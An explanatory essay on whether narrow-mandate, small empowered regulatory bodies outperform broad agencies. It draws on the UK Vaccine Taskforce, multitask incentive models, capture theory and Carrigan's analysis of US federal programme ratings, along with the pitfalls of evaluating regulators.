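# Do narrow mandates and small empowered teams regulate technology better than broad agencies?

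## What is being compared, and how can a regulator's performance be judged?

A regulator is a public body that writes or enforces rules for an industry or an activity, such as a medicines agency or a nuclear inspectorate. Whoever sets one up has to decide how many jobs to give it, how many people should do them and how much it may decide on its own. People have argued over these choices since at least 1937, when an American presidential committee complained that regulators were "miniature independent governments" outside anyone's control, as quoted in *The fatal flaws that stop regulators from succeeding* (Shipton, 2025). Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. In June 2023 UK ministers promised an AI taskforce with the "same agility and delegated authority" as the country's Vaccine Taskforce (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).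 In the United States, *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026 Research Agenda* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) still lists as open questions whether a commission or a single director should run a new digital regulator, and how its design could prevent capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

### The claim and its weaker versions

The strong form of the claim is that a small body with one job and the power to act will outperform a broad agency with many duties and a large staff. Much of its appeal comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Britain set up the Vaccine Taskforce as a temporary body with a defined job. In *Key features of the Vaccines Task Force* (2021), Patrick Vallance, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, attributed its success to a clear and measurable goal, experts hired quickly from outside government, and one accountable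 person who answered to the prime minister and could decide fast "with very few committees". The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a similar arrangement for other programmes, with a small oversight board and an integrated command, modelled on the American vaccine effort, Operation Warp Speed.

Both bodies paid for vaccines and helped to get them made, so the firms they dealt with wanted their business. Neither was a regulator. A regulator often deals with firms that would prefer to be left alone, and may have to do so for decades. Vallance acknowledged that some of the features he listed were specific to the task.

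People who would not defend the strong claim often defend a more modest one. The House of Lords' *Who Watches the Watchers* (2024) criticized the fact that many regulators had collected duties over the years, some of them conflicting, often with no indication of which came first. It favored the cases where Parliament had set a single duty or a primary objective. Someone could hold that view and still want a regulator with several thousand staff. A witness before a UK Parliament committee worried instead about the number of duties, citing a business rule of thumb that anyone with more than about four key performance indicators can be sure some of them are not key. The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an FDA for Algorithms* argues that a separate agency makes sense where a problem needs expertise that nobody else has, and that it is inefficient to give one agency unrelated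 problems that call for different expertise. None of these positions implies that small teams do better, or that a regulator should be free to act without approval.

### Three variables in one phrase

Mandate breadth is the number of distinct programmes, goals and industries that a body is responsible for. Carrigan and Poole (2015) call this "horizontal structure" in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments organise regulation. Breadth is hard to count because governments may define a mandate by a problem (the US Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with hazardous products), an industry (Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority oversees offshore oil and gas) or a task such as litigation. A commission for hazardous products covers one problem but a very large number of industries. Carrigan and Poole observe that even the duty to weigh benefits against costs is one goal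 if the agency describes it as "efficient regulation" and two if it does not.

A regulator with a narrow mandate can still have competing mandates, which are conflicting duties, above all promoting an industry and restraining it. A board that leases the seabed to oil companies and also polices their drilling covers only one industry, but more drilling serves its first duty and may undermine its second. An environmental agency that handles air, water and solid waste has a broader mandate with mostly compatible duties, though they still compete for staff and attention. Both bodies can suffer from goal ambiguity, which is uncertainty within an agency about what its goals mean or which comes first. Removing one of the oil board's duties would end its conflict, while the environmental agency might only need an order of priority.

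Team size is the number of people who do the relevant work, and an agency's total headcount can be a poor guide to it. An agency of five thousand may leave one class of product to a dozen specialists. The Vaccine Taskforce sat inside an existing department, which Vallance considered an advantage because the department could arrange contracts, computers and personnel quickly. The Taskforce is therefore an example of a small unit backed by a large organisation, rather than of a small organisation. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has similarly described itself as "a startup in the government". The level of comparison also affects how broad a body's mandate looks. Carrigan and Poole note that the number of missions tends to fall from ministry to agency to division, so a division will usually look more focused than a ministry simply because it is a lower-level unit.

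Decision authority is the power to act or bind others without another body's approval. It differs from discretion, which is officials' freedom to choose whom to inspect, what to buy or how to act within the rules. An inspector may have complete discretion over which factory to visit but no authority to close it. Decision authority is also distinct from independence from politicians, which Carrigan and Poole call "vertical structure". The head of the Vaccine Taskforce could act quickly because the prime minister backed the decision, whereas a commissioner may be able to act because the president cannot dismiss them.

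A regulator's authority also depends on more than the law. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while real authority is effective control over decisions. Shipton argues that the independence of many regulators is illusory in practice, because the government funds them, can give them directions and chooses whether to reappoint their senior officials. Researchers who study central banks have faced the same difficulty. Carrigan and Poole describe how these researchers check whether a bank actually finances the government's debt, rather than relying on the statute alone.

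If each of the three variables takes just two values, there are eight possible kinds of body.

| Row | Mandate | Team | Authority | What such a body might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow | Small | Decides | A task force with one job, whose head can sign contracts |
| 2 | Narrow | Small | Needs approval | An expert panel on one class of medicine that advises a minister |
| 3 | Narrow | Large | Decides | A nuclear inspectorate with hundreds of inspectors and the power to shut a plant |
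| 4 | Narrow | Large | Needs approval | A big testing laboratory for one technology that reports to another regulator |
| 5 | Broad | Small | Decides | A small country's single regulator for energy, water and telephones |
| 6 | Broad | Small | Needs approval | A unit at the centre of government that comments on every ministry's draft rules |
| 7 | Broad | Large | Decides | An environmental agency that issues binding rules on air, water and waste |
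| 8 | Broad | Large | Needs approval | A ministry's general inspectorate whose orders need a minister's signature |

"Small empowered team" usually means row 1, and its admirers tend to contrast it with row 8. Suppose that performance is a baseline plus *b* for a narrow mandate, *c* for a small team and *d* for the authority to decide. The gap between rows 1 and 8 is then *b* + *c* + *d*, and more comparisons between those two rows can't separate the three effects. A gap of ten points could come entirely from *d*. A small team could even lower performance, if the other two effects are large enough to outweigh the harm. The variables may also work only in combination. For example, authority might help a team that has one job but not a team that has twelve. Isolating one variable requires pairs of rows that differ in only one column, such as rows 1 and 2 for authority or rows 3 and 7 for breadth.

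The broad agency in the strong claim often belongs in row 7. A large environmental agency can bind whole industries, which is more formal authority than most task forces get. Its critics usually mean that no team inside the agency can act until several layers of management have signed off. So it has to be clear whether "authority" refers to the agency's or the team's.

### Ways to measure performance

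Outputs are the work a regulator does, such as inspections or reports, while outcomes are changes in the world, such as fewer deaths. The public wants outcomes, but these may take years to show, whereas outputs are easy to count every month. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that regulators are less likely than other agencies to judge themselves by outcomes. One reason is surely that some outcomes are rare. A nuclear regulator may go twenty years without a serious accident whether it is designed well or badly. Central banks have an advantage, as Carrigan and Poole point out, because they can track a clear outcome, inflation.

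A regulator's output can grow while the outcome barely changes, as happened in Connecticut's campaign against speeding. In December 1955, at the end of a year in which 324 people died on the state's roads, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced a thirty-day licence suspension for a first speeding conviction and longer ones for repeat offenders. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) measures enforcement by the number of licences suspended for speeding. The state suspended 5,398 in the first half of 1956, more than twenty times the 231 suspended in the same months of 1955. By the beginning of September 1956, 194 people had died on the roads, against 195 at the same point a year before.

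Other measures also have limits. Speed, the time from an application to a decision, matters a great deal to firms, but a regulator can improve it by checking less, so it should be judged alongside error rates. For a body that grants approvals, these are how often it lets a harmful product through and how often it keeps a safe one out. A regulator that wants to avoid criticism has reason to be slow, because newspapers report the victims of harmful products, while people who would have gained from a blocked product rarely know it. Expert ratings, such as the scores that the US budget office once gave to nearly all federal programmes, cover agencies with nothing else in common, but they depend on what the raters value. Cost can mean the regulator's own budget or the much larger sums that firms spend on compliance.

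An essay on evaluation in The Regulatory Review recommends net benefits, meaning all benefits minus all costs, as generally the best single indicator. If the benefits can't be expressed in money, the evaluator uses the cost of achieving a given level of impact or, failing that, the impact alone. Net benefits are especially useful for judging a narrow regulator, which may do its own job very well while the harm moves elsewhere, as when a factory stops sending a pollutant up its chimney and puts it into a river. An indicator limited to the regulator's own mandate would show a success because it would leave out the harm to the river, which net benefits would include.

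Shipton finds no universally accepted framework for judging regulators, and says that different frameworks are used at different times, which leaves almost no consistent record of performance. The choice of measure can therefore determine in advance which kind of regulator looks better. Measuring speed will tend to favour a body with few committees, while counting the problems that nobody dealt with will tend to favour a broad one.

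### Why simple comparisons mislead

Even with a good measure of performance, it is hard to tell what caused a difference, because governments do not assign tasks at random. A task force tends to get an urgent, well-defined job that has the prime minister's attention, while a standing agency keeps the ongoing routine work. If the task force does better, its job may simply have been easier. Selection can also make the task force look worse, when ministers create it to take on a problem that everyone else has failed to solve. Carrigan and Poole add that a regulator's structure usually results from political bargaining among people who may care little about implementation.

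Reorganisations, moreover, tend to follow disasters. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Japanese nuclear accident, Carrigan and Poole report, the consensus advice was to break up the regulator responsible. A disaster year is by definition an unusually bad one, and the years after it will on average be less bad whatever the government does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For a series with no trend, the expected figure for next year is

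average + *r* × (this year − average),

where *r* is the correlation between one year and the next. If an industry has 100 accidents in an average year and 140 in its worst, and *r* is 0.25, one should expect 110 the year after. A minister who split the regulator in between would be able to announce 30 fewer accidents.

Campbell and Ross found this difficulty in Connecticut. Deaths fell by 12.3 per cent in 1956, to 284, and Governor Ribicoff claimed that forty lives had been saved. But 1955 had been the worst year of the decade, and the fall was less than half the size of the previous year's rise. In neighbouring Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, the death rate rose in 1955 and fell in 1956 by even more than Connecticut's. The longer record gave Ribicoff's claim more support, since Connecticut's deaths went on falling until 1959 while Rhode Island's climbed. Campbell and Ross concluded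 that the crackdown might have had an effect but that they could not prove it.

A regulator's funding and record-keeping often change along with its structure. The British announcement that gave the AI taskforce its delegated authority also gave it an initial £100 million, and a merger or split may cut or double an agency's budget. If results then improve, the change in budget is as good an explanation as the change in structure. Changes in record-keeping can also alter the results. Campbell and Ross mention that recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from the local police. Similarly, a new regulator that counts accidents more carefully than the old one will appear to have caused an increase.

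Survivorship bias is the remaining problem, and it affects small teams most. People remember and write about the task forces that succeeded. *Lessons from the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce* is based on interviews with three of that body's senior members, who credited a clear mission, an expert team, an appetite for risk and empowered governance. They may well be right, but if governments had set up twenty bodies with those features and only three had succeeded, interviews at those three would produce the same list. Researchers would have to study the seventeen failures to learn that the features don't guarantee success, and most failed task forces close without anyone asking their staff for lessons.

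### What a good comparison would need

The aim is to know what would have happened to the same problem under a different design. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, an account of work at the research institute Resources for the Future, describes building a credible version of that alternative as the hardest part of judging any rule after the fact. The Regulatory Review essay ranks randomised experiments first, then statistical studies of existing data, then matched case studies. No government is likely to assign whole agencies at random, but it could randomise something smaller, for instance by letting a randomly chosen half of its regional offices issue penalties without sign-off from headquarters. This would test the effect of authority while keeping mandate and staffing the same.

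Researchers usually have to study reforms that were made for other reasons. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), stresses how much care it takes to attribute an effect to a particular procedure, and the same is true of a particular structure. The Connecticut study is a fair guide to how to do this. A good comparison uses many years of figures from both before and after the change, so that a single terrible year does not serve as the baseline, and it includes similar places that did not reorganise. The reform may still affect those places. Campbell and Ross suspected that drivers in adjoining states might also have slowed down, and a neighbouring regulator may copy a reform it admires.

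Researchers comparing regulators should also fix their measures before looking at the results, including at least one outcome and one kind of error, and should track budgets and changes in record-keeping separately. The sample should start from every body that a government set up for a given kind of job, including those it later abolished. The bodies should differ in only one column of the grid at a time, or there should be enough of them, in enough different rows, to separate the columns' effects statistically. But Campbell and Ross thought a missing control damages a conclusion only when someone can name a plausible rival explanation that the control would have ruled out. For regulators, a change of budget or a return to normal after a disaster is nearly always plausible enough to need checking.

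## Why might a narrow mandate help a regulator, and why might it hurt?

A narrow mandate might help mostly because officials with several duties tend to put their effort into some and neglect others. It might hurt partly because agencies can work less well when they divide a problem between them, and partly because an industry can more easily win over an agency that deals with nobody else.

### Effort and measurement

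If a school pays its teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on creative thinking, which the tests miss. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this problem. In their model, a reward for one task makes people work harder, but it can also draw their attention away from their other tasks. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward should be.

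A regulator that issues drilling permits and also tries to prevent accidents could have the same problem. Anyone can count permits, whereas nobody can count the accidents that inspectors prevented. Let *a*₁ be the effort that an official puts into permits and *a*₂ the effort that goes into prevention. In a simple version of the model, the official's cost of effort is

½(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + 2γ*a*₁*a*₂),

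where γ measures how much the tasks compete for the official's energy. If γ is positive, work on permits makes each further hour on prevention more tiring. The official gains *b*₁ for each unit of effort on permits and *b*₂ for each unit on prevention. These rewards may be promotion, a minister's praise or, for prevention, simply professional pride. The official keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which means that

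*b*₁ = *a*₁ + γ*a*₂ and *b*₂ = *a*₂ + γ*a*₁.

Solving the two equations for prevention gives

*a*₂ = (*b*₂ − γ*b*₁) / (1 − γ²).

In an invented example, γ is 0.5 and the reward for prevention is 1. If the reward for permits is also 1, the official puts an effort of 0.67 into each task. If a minister then starts publishing monthly permit totals and the reward for permits rises to 1.8, prevention effort falls to 0.13, even though the reward for it is unchanged. Permit effort rises to 1.73, so the official is working harder overall. At a permit reward of 2, prevention would stop. An official whose only task was prevention would put an effort of 1 into it.

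Adding a separate prevention agency, which would seem to raise prevention from 0.13 to 1, also adds a second set of staff. The original agency could have used extra staff too, so the fair comparison is between two officials who each do both tasks and two who specialise.

| Reward for permits | Two generalists: permits | Two generalists: prevention | Two specialists: permits | Two specialists: prevention |
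|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 3.47 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 1 |

With equal rewards, the generalists do more of both tasks, because effort on any one task becomes steadily more tiring in this model and they can divide theirs between two. The specialists do more prevention only once the permit reward passes 1.25. Even at 1.8, using specialists adds 0.73 units of prevention but loses 1.67 units of permit work, which is a good trade if accidents are very harmful and a poor one if they are minor. The model leaves out what specialists learn from doing one job for years, which would favor specialists, and the cost of rent and management for a second agency, which would favor generalists.

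Some remedies would cost less than a second agency. The minister could stop publishing the totals, and if the permit reward then went back to 1, prevention would go back to 0.67. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. If careless work would make the whole job worthless, the homeowner should pay a flat fee, with no bonus for speed. They also find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. A broad agency can do this by setting up two departments, but its head still has to divide a budget between them, and a minister who wants more permits can pressure the head. A separate agency would escape that pressure only if somebody also protected its budget.

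All of this assumes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the effect reverses when work on one task makes the other easier. For example, an engineer who has spent a week on a permit application already knows the well when she inspects it. With γ at −0.5, an official with both tasks puts 2 into prevention when the permit reward is 1, and 2.53 when it is 1.8. Taking permits away would cut prevention to 1. So a reformer needs to find out whether the two duties help or hinder each other before deciding whether to separate them.

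### Missions and careers

Civil servants rarely earn bonuses for issuing permits. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, explains why financial incentives in government are likely to be weak. Many government goals are hard to measure, no one has agreed on how much weight each should get, and an agency often has no counterpart to compare it with. Officials still care about their reputations because they hope for promotion or a job elsewhere, but a broad mandate can weaken that motive too.

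In Tirole's model, an official's results equal ability multiplied by effort, and future employers use the results to guess the official's ability. If everyone expects officials to ignore a task, employers learn nothing about ability from the results, so an official gains nothing by trying and the expectation comes true. If everyone expects officials to take the task seriously, a poor result damages the official's reputation, so the official works at it. Both outcomes are stable, but a clear mission helps to bring about the second because officials and their future employers then know which results count.

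In a third pattern, half the officials in an agency with several goals pursue one goal and half pursue another, and outsiders can't tell which official did what. Outsiders then give officials less credit for good results and less blame for bad ones. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, found that having several goals weakens officials' incentives, and weakens them further when outsiders are unsure which goals the agency is pursuing. They concluded that agencies with several goals will receive less autonomy. If they are right, narrow agencies will tend to have more autonomy whether or not a reformer chose to give it to them, and anyone who simply compares narrow and broad agencies would credit the narrow mandate with the effects of that autonomy.

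Concentrating on a single mission also has a drawback. Tirole imagines an official with two tasks, where a person of low ability would fail at both regardless of effort. One success is therefore enough to prove high ability, so an able official puts all their effort into one task, even though the public may have wanted both done. The official has a career reason to divide the effort only if employers look for success at both tasks.

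In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson admired agencies with clearly defined goals, such as the US Social Security Administration, whose job was to pay benefits on time and accurately. The agency later had to judge disability claims too, and Carrigan and Poole report that this seriously damaged its culture, because staff used to serving claimants had to start doubting them. US immigration officials also had conflicting tasks, because they had to find and remove people who were in the country illegally while helping farms bring in foreign workers, and their morale was low. In experiments, individual workers also tend to perform better with specific, difficult goals, and to lose time working out their priorities when they have several goals.

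But an agency can pursue a much narrower mission than its legal mandate. The law requires the US Forest Service to look after wildlife, water, grazing, minerals and timber. According to Carrigan and Poole, it long made timber its priority by hiring and training people who would fit in and by moving rangers around so that they did not become too attached to local communities. This helped rangers across the country make fairly consistent decisions. The agency's leaders gained much of the expected benefit of a narrow mandate without any change in the law, but the agency performed its other duties less well.

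Two agencies with the same mandate can also develop different missions. Britain's Financial Services Authority and the banking supervisor inside the Bank of Israel both had to keep banks sound and protect their customers. When the press and politicians demanded more attention to customers, the Israeli supervisor resisted because it regarded the soundness of banks as its real job. The British agency, which wanted to be a world leader in regulation, focused on customers and neglected bank soundness, leaving Britain more exposed to the financial crisis that followed. This comparison covers only two countries, whose banks differed in other ways, but it suggests that the number of duties an agency has does not show which ones its staff care about.

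### Neglected goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses this research to predict that a broad agency will neglect duties that are both hard to measure and in conflict with a more measurable goal. A duty with only one of these features may be safe. For example, if cleaner rivers are hard to measure but are a by-product of something the agency is proud of, it has no reason to neglect them. Biber stresses that neglect can occur even if officials are neither lazy nor influenced by industry.

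American medicines regulation seems to follow this pattern to some extent. The Food and Drug Administration built its reputation on careful scientific review of new drugs, and Carrigan and Poole say that it has paid less attention to drugs already on the market. A separate agency for those drugs might watch them more closely, and it might be less embarrassed than the reviewers to discover that an approval had been a mistake. However, it would need much of the information that the reviewers had gathered.

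Biber is cautious about splitting agencies because it is often infeasible. A government could give timber to one body and wildlife to another, but loggers and owls would still need the same trees. The two bodies would have to negotiate over every forest or have a minister settle their disputes.

A narrow mandate may also help a government that keeps its broad agencies intact, because it can give a narrow agency a say in their decisions. In the United States, an agency planning something that might harm an endangered species must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, and outside groups can sue to enforce the requirement. In a weaker version, the narrow agency can only comment. Biber expects stronger powers to better protect the goal the broad agency neglects, but also to cause more litigation and delay.

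### What agencies lose by dividing the work

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes a March 2010 debate in a committee of the US House of Representatives over whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should keep supervising banks as well as setting monetary policy. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, said that the Fed's expertise made it a better supervisor, and that supervision gave it data it needed for monetary policy and for deciding when to lend to a bank in trouble. Critics replied that several large banks had failed under the Fed's supervision. They also suspected that it might set monetary policy to protect weak banks and hide its own mistakes.

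Bernanke was defending his own agency's powers, but his point about data does not depend on his motives. Two goals can conflict even when pursuing them requires the same information. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed and created a vice-chairman to give it more weight, but moved consumer protection, which the Fed had shared with several other agencies, into a new bureau with that single purpose.

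Separate agencies can share information, but each has to know what the others would want and spend time on requests that do nothing for its own results. The 9/11 Commission thought that the agencies protecting America's borders needed incentives to share intelligence. The number of relationships to maintain also grows faster than the number of agencies. If every agency has to deal with every other, three agencies have three relationships and eight have twenty-eight.

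Dividing a problem among agencies may leave cases that no agency regards as its own, or several agencies doing the same work. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish such duplication from the wider range of situations in which agencies share responsibility. Agencies can write rules jointly or sign agreements about who does what, and Carrigan and Poole think these methods can remove at least some of the duplication. These methods do not remove the disputes over jurisdiction that make such agreements necessary. The American offshore oil regulator that the government broke up after the 2010 spill had been created by a merger meant to end such disputes.

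Some duplication is useful. If one inspectorate misses a dangerous fault 10 per cent of the time, two that work independently will both miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But if each relaxes because it assumes the other is looking, and so misses the fault 30 per cent of the time, they will both miss it 9 per cent of the time. The government would then pay for two inspectorates and get little more safety than from one.

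Small agencies may also be unable to afford what a large one can share among its programmes. If a laboratory costs £10 million a year and five programmes use it equally, each programme's share is £2 million. If the programmes become separate agencies, they can each build a laboratory or share one, with disputes over whose samples are tested first. Agencies with narrow mandates can share laboratories, lawyers and computer systems, but they then depend on a provider they do not control.

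Narrow agencies are also prone to tunnel vision. Wilson, quoted by Tirole, warned that an agency with a strong mission gives "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside it. His examples include diplomats who take little interest in embassy security and admirals from aircraft carriers who will not press for more minesweepers. A regulator may similarly overlook the benefits of whatever it regulates. If it is held responsible only for accidents, it has little reason to approve anything risky, however useful.

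Tirole still sees a use for agencies with a single goal. If one agency argues for safety and another for production, each will look for evidence that the other would prefer to ignore, much as opposing lawyers do. The arrangement needs a judge, such as a minister or a court, with enough time and knowledge to weigh the two cases. Without one, the result will depend on which agency has the stronger powers.

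### Capture and collusion

Suppose a ruling would give five firms £20 million each and cost 20 million households £5 each. The firms would have every reason to lobby, while no household would find it worth reading the proposal. If a regulator oversees only that industry, its staff may hear from almost nobody but the firms. They learn the business from those firms and may hope to work for them later.

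The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that regulators of a single industry are easier to capture than regulators of several. A regulator of many industries has other sources of support when it offends one of them, and the industries may watch each other. If a transport regulator exempts railways from a costly safety rule, road hauliers will object, and they know enough about freight to make a good case. Carrigan and Poole cite 2010 work by Rachel Barkow, another legal scholar, for the view that protecting regulators from such pressure matters most where an industry's interests are highly concentrated. The protection they discuss there is funding outside politicians' control, which a narrow agency could have as easily as a broad one.

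A broad mandate gives less protection if the agency assigns each industry to its own division. The division's staff may depend on that industry as much as a separate agency's staff would, although the broad agency's head can still overrule them. Rivalry between industries also doesn't help when they all want the same thing, such as lighter penalties. An inspector who covers ten industries may know so little about each that she has to accept what the firms tell her.

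Tirole's explanation of capture, developed with the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, assumes that officials know more about a firm than their political superiors do. Officials can therefore do the firm a favour by keeping quiet. Governments can respond by tying officials to rigid rules, which leave them fewer favours to offer but also prevent honest officials from using what they know.

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and David Martimort proposed dividing the regulation of a firm between two bodies as another safeguard. Each then knows only part of the firm's business and has less freedom to do it favours. For example, a water company might cut its costs by neglecting its pipes. A single regulator could keep quiet about both the savings and the leaks in return for a future job. If one regulator sets prices and another monitors leaks, the company has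 to make a deal with both, and either can expose it. The safeguard fails if the regulators collude with each other, and it brings the usual difficulties of coordination.

Macey's argument favours having a regulator oversee many industries, and Laffont and Martimort's favours having more than one regulator oversee a firm. A government can do both. An agency that handles one problem across many industries, like the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, would avoid most of the conflicts in the two-task model and be hard for any one industry to capture. Its likely weakness is expertise, because nobody can know every product well.

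### When each design should do better

A separate agency should handle a hard-to-measure duty better if that duty conflicts with a more measurable one and nobody can reduce the pressure to favour the measurable one. The most likely candidates for a split are agencies that both promote and police an industry. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* finds the problem in agencies whose staff have to support and restrain the same targets. The new agency would also need a secure budget and someone above it to weigh its advice against other aims. This argument gives no reason to keep the staff small, and a split may well require more people in total.

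Combining duties should work better if they rely on the same information or equipment and don't conflict much. An inspector who checks both a factory's chimney and its drains can notice when waste moves from one to the other. A broad mandate also has an advantage where a narrower regulator would oversee only one industry, as long as the broad agency doesn't give that industry a division of its own.

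Whether to split an agency is hardest to judge when its goals conflict but the work depends on shared information, as in bank supervision. A split would then reduce the neglect of one duty but make both harder to carry out, and only evidence can show which effect is larger. Carrigan found that American regulators with several purposes perform worse than others, but concluded that combining purposes can sometimes be better than dividing them. Both can be true because an agency with conflicting duties may do worse than agencies with easier jobs, yet better than two separate agencies would have done with the same duties.

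## Do agencies with more programmes perform worse?

On average they do, at least in the United States. Federal agencies with more programmes tend to achieve less of what they set out to do, and regulators that also do other kinds of work score well below other agencies. Most of this evidence comes from Christopher Carrigan, a public policy professor at George Washington University, in a 2012 dissertation, a 2017 book and a 2018 article. He studied mandate breadth and competing mandates. He did not measure how many people did each job or how much they could decide without approval, so his work is not evidence for small or empowered teams.

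### The federal ratings

Between 2002 and 2008 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which draws up the president's budget, rated nearly every federal programme using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool, or PART. OMB's examiners worked with agency staff, who could appeal against a score. Each programme received separate scores for its purpose and design, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which made up half the overall grade and reflected how far the programme had met its goals.

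PART also sorted programmes into seven types, including regulation, research, loans and services that federal employees deliver themselves (Thomas and Jung, 2012, *The Effects of Program Type and Goal Ambiguity On Performance*). Carrigan could therefore see which programmes were regulatory, but OMB often recorded only a programme's department. For example, it listed the Cochran Fellowship Program under the Department of Agriculture, although the department's Foreign Agricultural Service runs it. Carrigan searched government websites to match 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies. He then averaged the scores within each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more money. The agencies' scores ranged from 2.5 to 93.25 out of 100, with an average of 54.55.

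Because of this weighting, the scores may miss some of the neglect that the multitask model predicts. If one programme takes 95 per cent of an agency's money, the agency could ignore all its other programmes and lose at most five points.

### Regulators with other duties

Carrigan classed an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one programme of another type. Administrative work that supported regulation did not count as another purpose.

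| Kind of agency | Number of agencies | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The 38 multiple-purpose regulators scored 9 points lower than the other 106 agencies. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, puts the multiple-purpose regulators 32 per cent below other regulators and 17 per cent below non-regulators. The dissertation's averages put them 24 per cent below other regulators and 15 per cent below non-regulators. The review's percentages match how much higher the other two groups scored, not how much lower the multiple-purpose regulators did.

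The two groups might differ in other ways, so Carrigan compared agencies with similar budgets and similar politics. He measured politics with a survey in which academics, journalists and think-tank staff placed agencies on a scale from liberal to conservative. In this comparison, the gap was 9.5 points, or about a fifth of the average multiple-purpose regulator's score. The gap was also 9.5 points when he compared agencies within the same department, so differences between departments, such as the Treasury and the Department of Education, could not explain the result.

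The 9.5-point gap is large but imprecisely estimated, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points. Structure, politics and budget together account for only 11 per cent of the variation in agencies' scores. One multiple-purpose regulator scored 86.8, far above the average for agencies that only regulate.

If breadth itself lowered performance, other combinations of work should have a similar effect. Carrigan tested six, and found clearly lower scores only for agencies that combined direct federal services with other work. They scored 11 points lower than other agencies. He concluded that combining functions does not generally harm performance, but his estimates are too uncertain to show this. Agencies that combined block grants, which the federal government distributes by formula, with other work scored 7 points lower. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from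 16 points lower to 2 points higher, so the true difference could easily be as large as the one for regulators. The estimate was close to zero only for research programmes.

### How extra programmes could lead to worse results

In his 2018 article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan looked beyond regulators to agencies in general and found that those with more programmes performed worse. He traced this to the greater chance that an agency would have to both support and restrain the same people or firms. A fisheries agency, for example, might lend money to boat owners under one programme and limit their catch under another. Its staff would then be less sure what they were meant to do and less likely to achieve the agency's goals.

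The chance that an agency's programmes conflict can rise quickly as it adds more, because each new programme may clash with any of the existing ones. An agency with four programmes has six pairs of programmes, while an agency with ten has forty-five. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 2 per cent chance of placing conflicting demands on the same firms, independently of the other pairs. The agency with four programmes would then have an 11 per cent chance of at least one conflict, and the agency with ten would have a 60 per cent chance. Two agencies with ten programmes each could still differ greatly, since programmes that serve ten different groups may never conflict.

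Researchers call this kind of explanation mediation, because one factor affects another through something in between. To test it, they measure the gap, then see how much of it remains when they compare agencies that are alike on the factor in between. Carrigan's dissertation includes an early version of this test, which covers staff uncertainty but not conflicts over programme targets. It uses two government surveys, from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 replies from federal employees. One item was the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities."

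In multiple-purpose regulators, 29.1 per cent of staff strongly agreed with the statement, compared with 32.3 per cent in other agencies. Among agencies of the same kind, each extra percentage point of strong agreement went with a results score about 0.48 points higher. A shortfall of 3.1 percentage points in clarity would therefore lower the score by about

3.1 × 0.48 ≈ 1.5 points.

When Carrigan added the survey answers to his main comparison, the gap between multiple-purpose regulators and other agencies fell from 9.5 points to 8.2. Staff uncertainty, as measured by the survey question, accounts for about a seventh of the gap.

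A poor survey question could hide a larger effect, so Carrigan tried two other measures. Averaging all the answers, instead of using the share who strongly agreed, left a gap of 7.7 points, and combining three questions about goals left a gap of 8.7. When he compared agencies only within departments, the link between clarity and results almost vanished, but the gap for multiple-purpose regulators remained. The link may be real but too hard to detect this way, because many departments contributed only one or two agencies to his data. It may also reflect something else that differs between departments, such as the quality of their leaders.

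The 2018 article gives more weight to conflict over programme targets than to staff uncertainty. Its abstract attributes the poor results of agencies with many programmes "largely" to such conflict, although its advice to practitioners attributes them only "partly" to it. Conflict might do harm by making staff uncertain, but it might also slow decisions or make firms reluctant to confide in an agency that both funds and fines them. None of these figures can rule out the possibility that a bad director causes both the staff's confusion and the poor results.

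### Other evidence on unclear goals

An earlier paper, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005), supports the link between unclear goals and poor performance with almost the reverse method. It measured ambiguity from the plans and reports that agencies sent to Congress, and performance from a survey of federal employees. Carrigan asked employees about clarity and used OMB's ratings for performance. Because the two studies used different sources for both measures, a flaw in one survey or one set of ratings could not easily explain why they agree.

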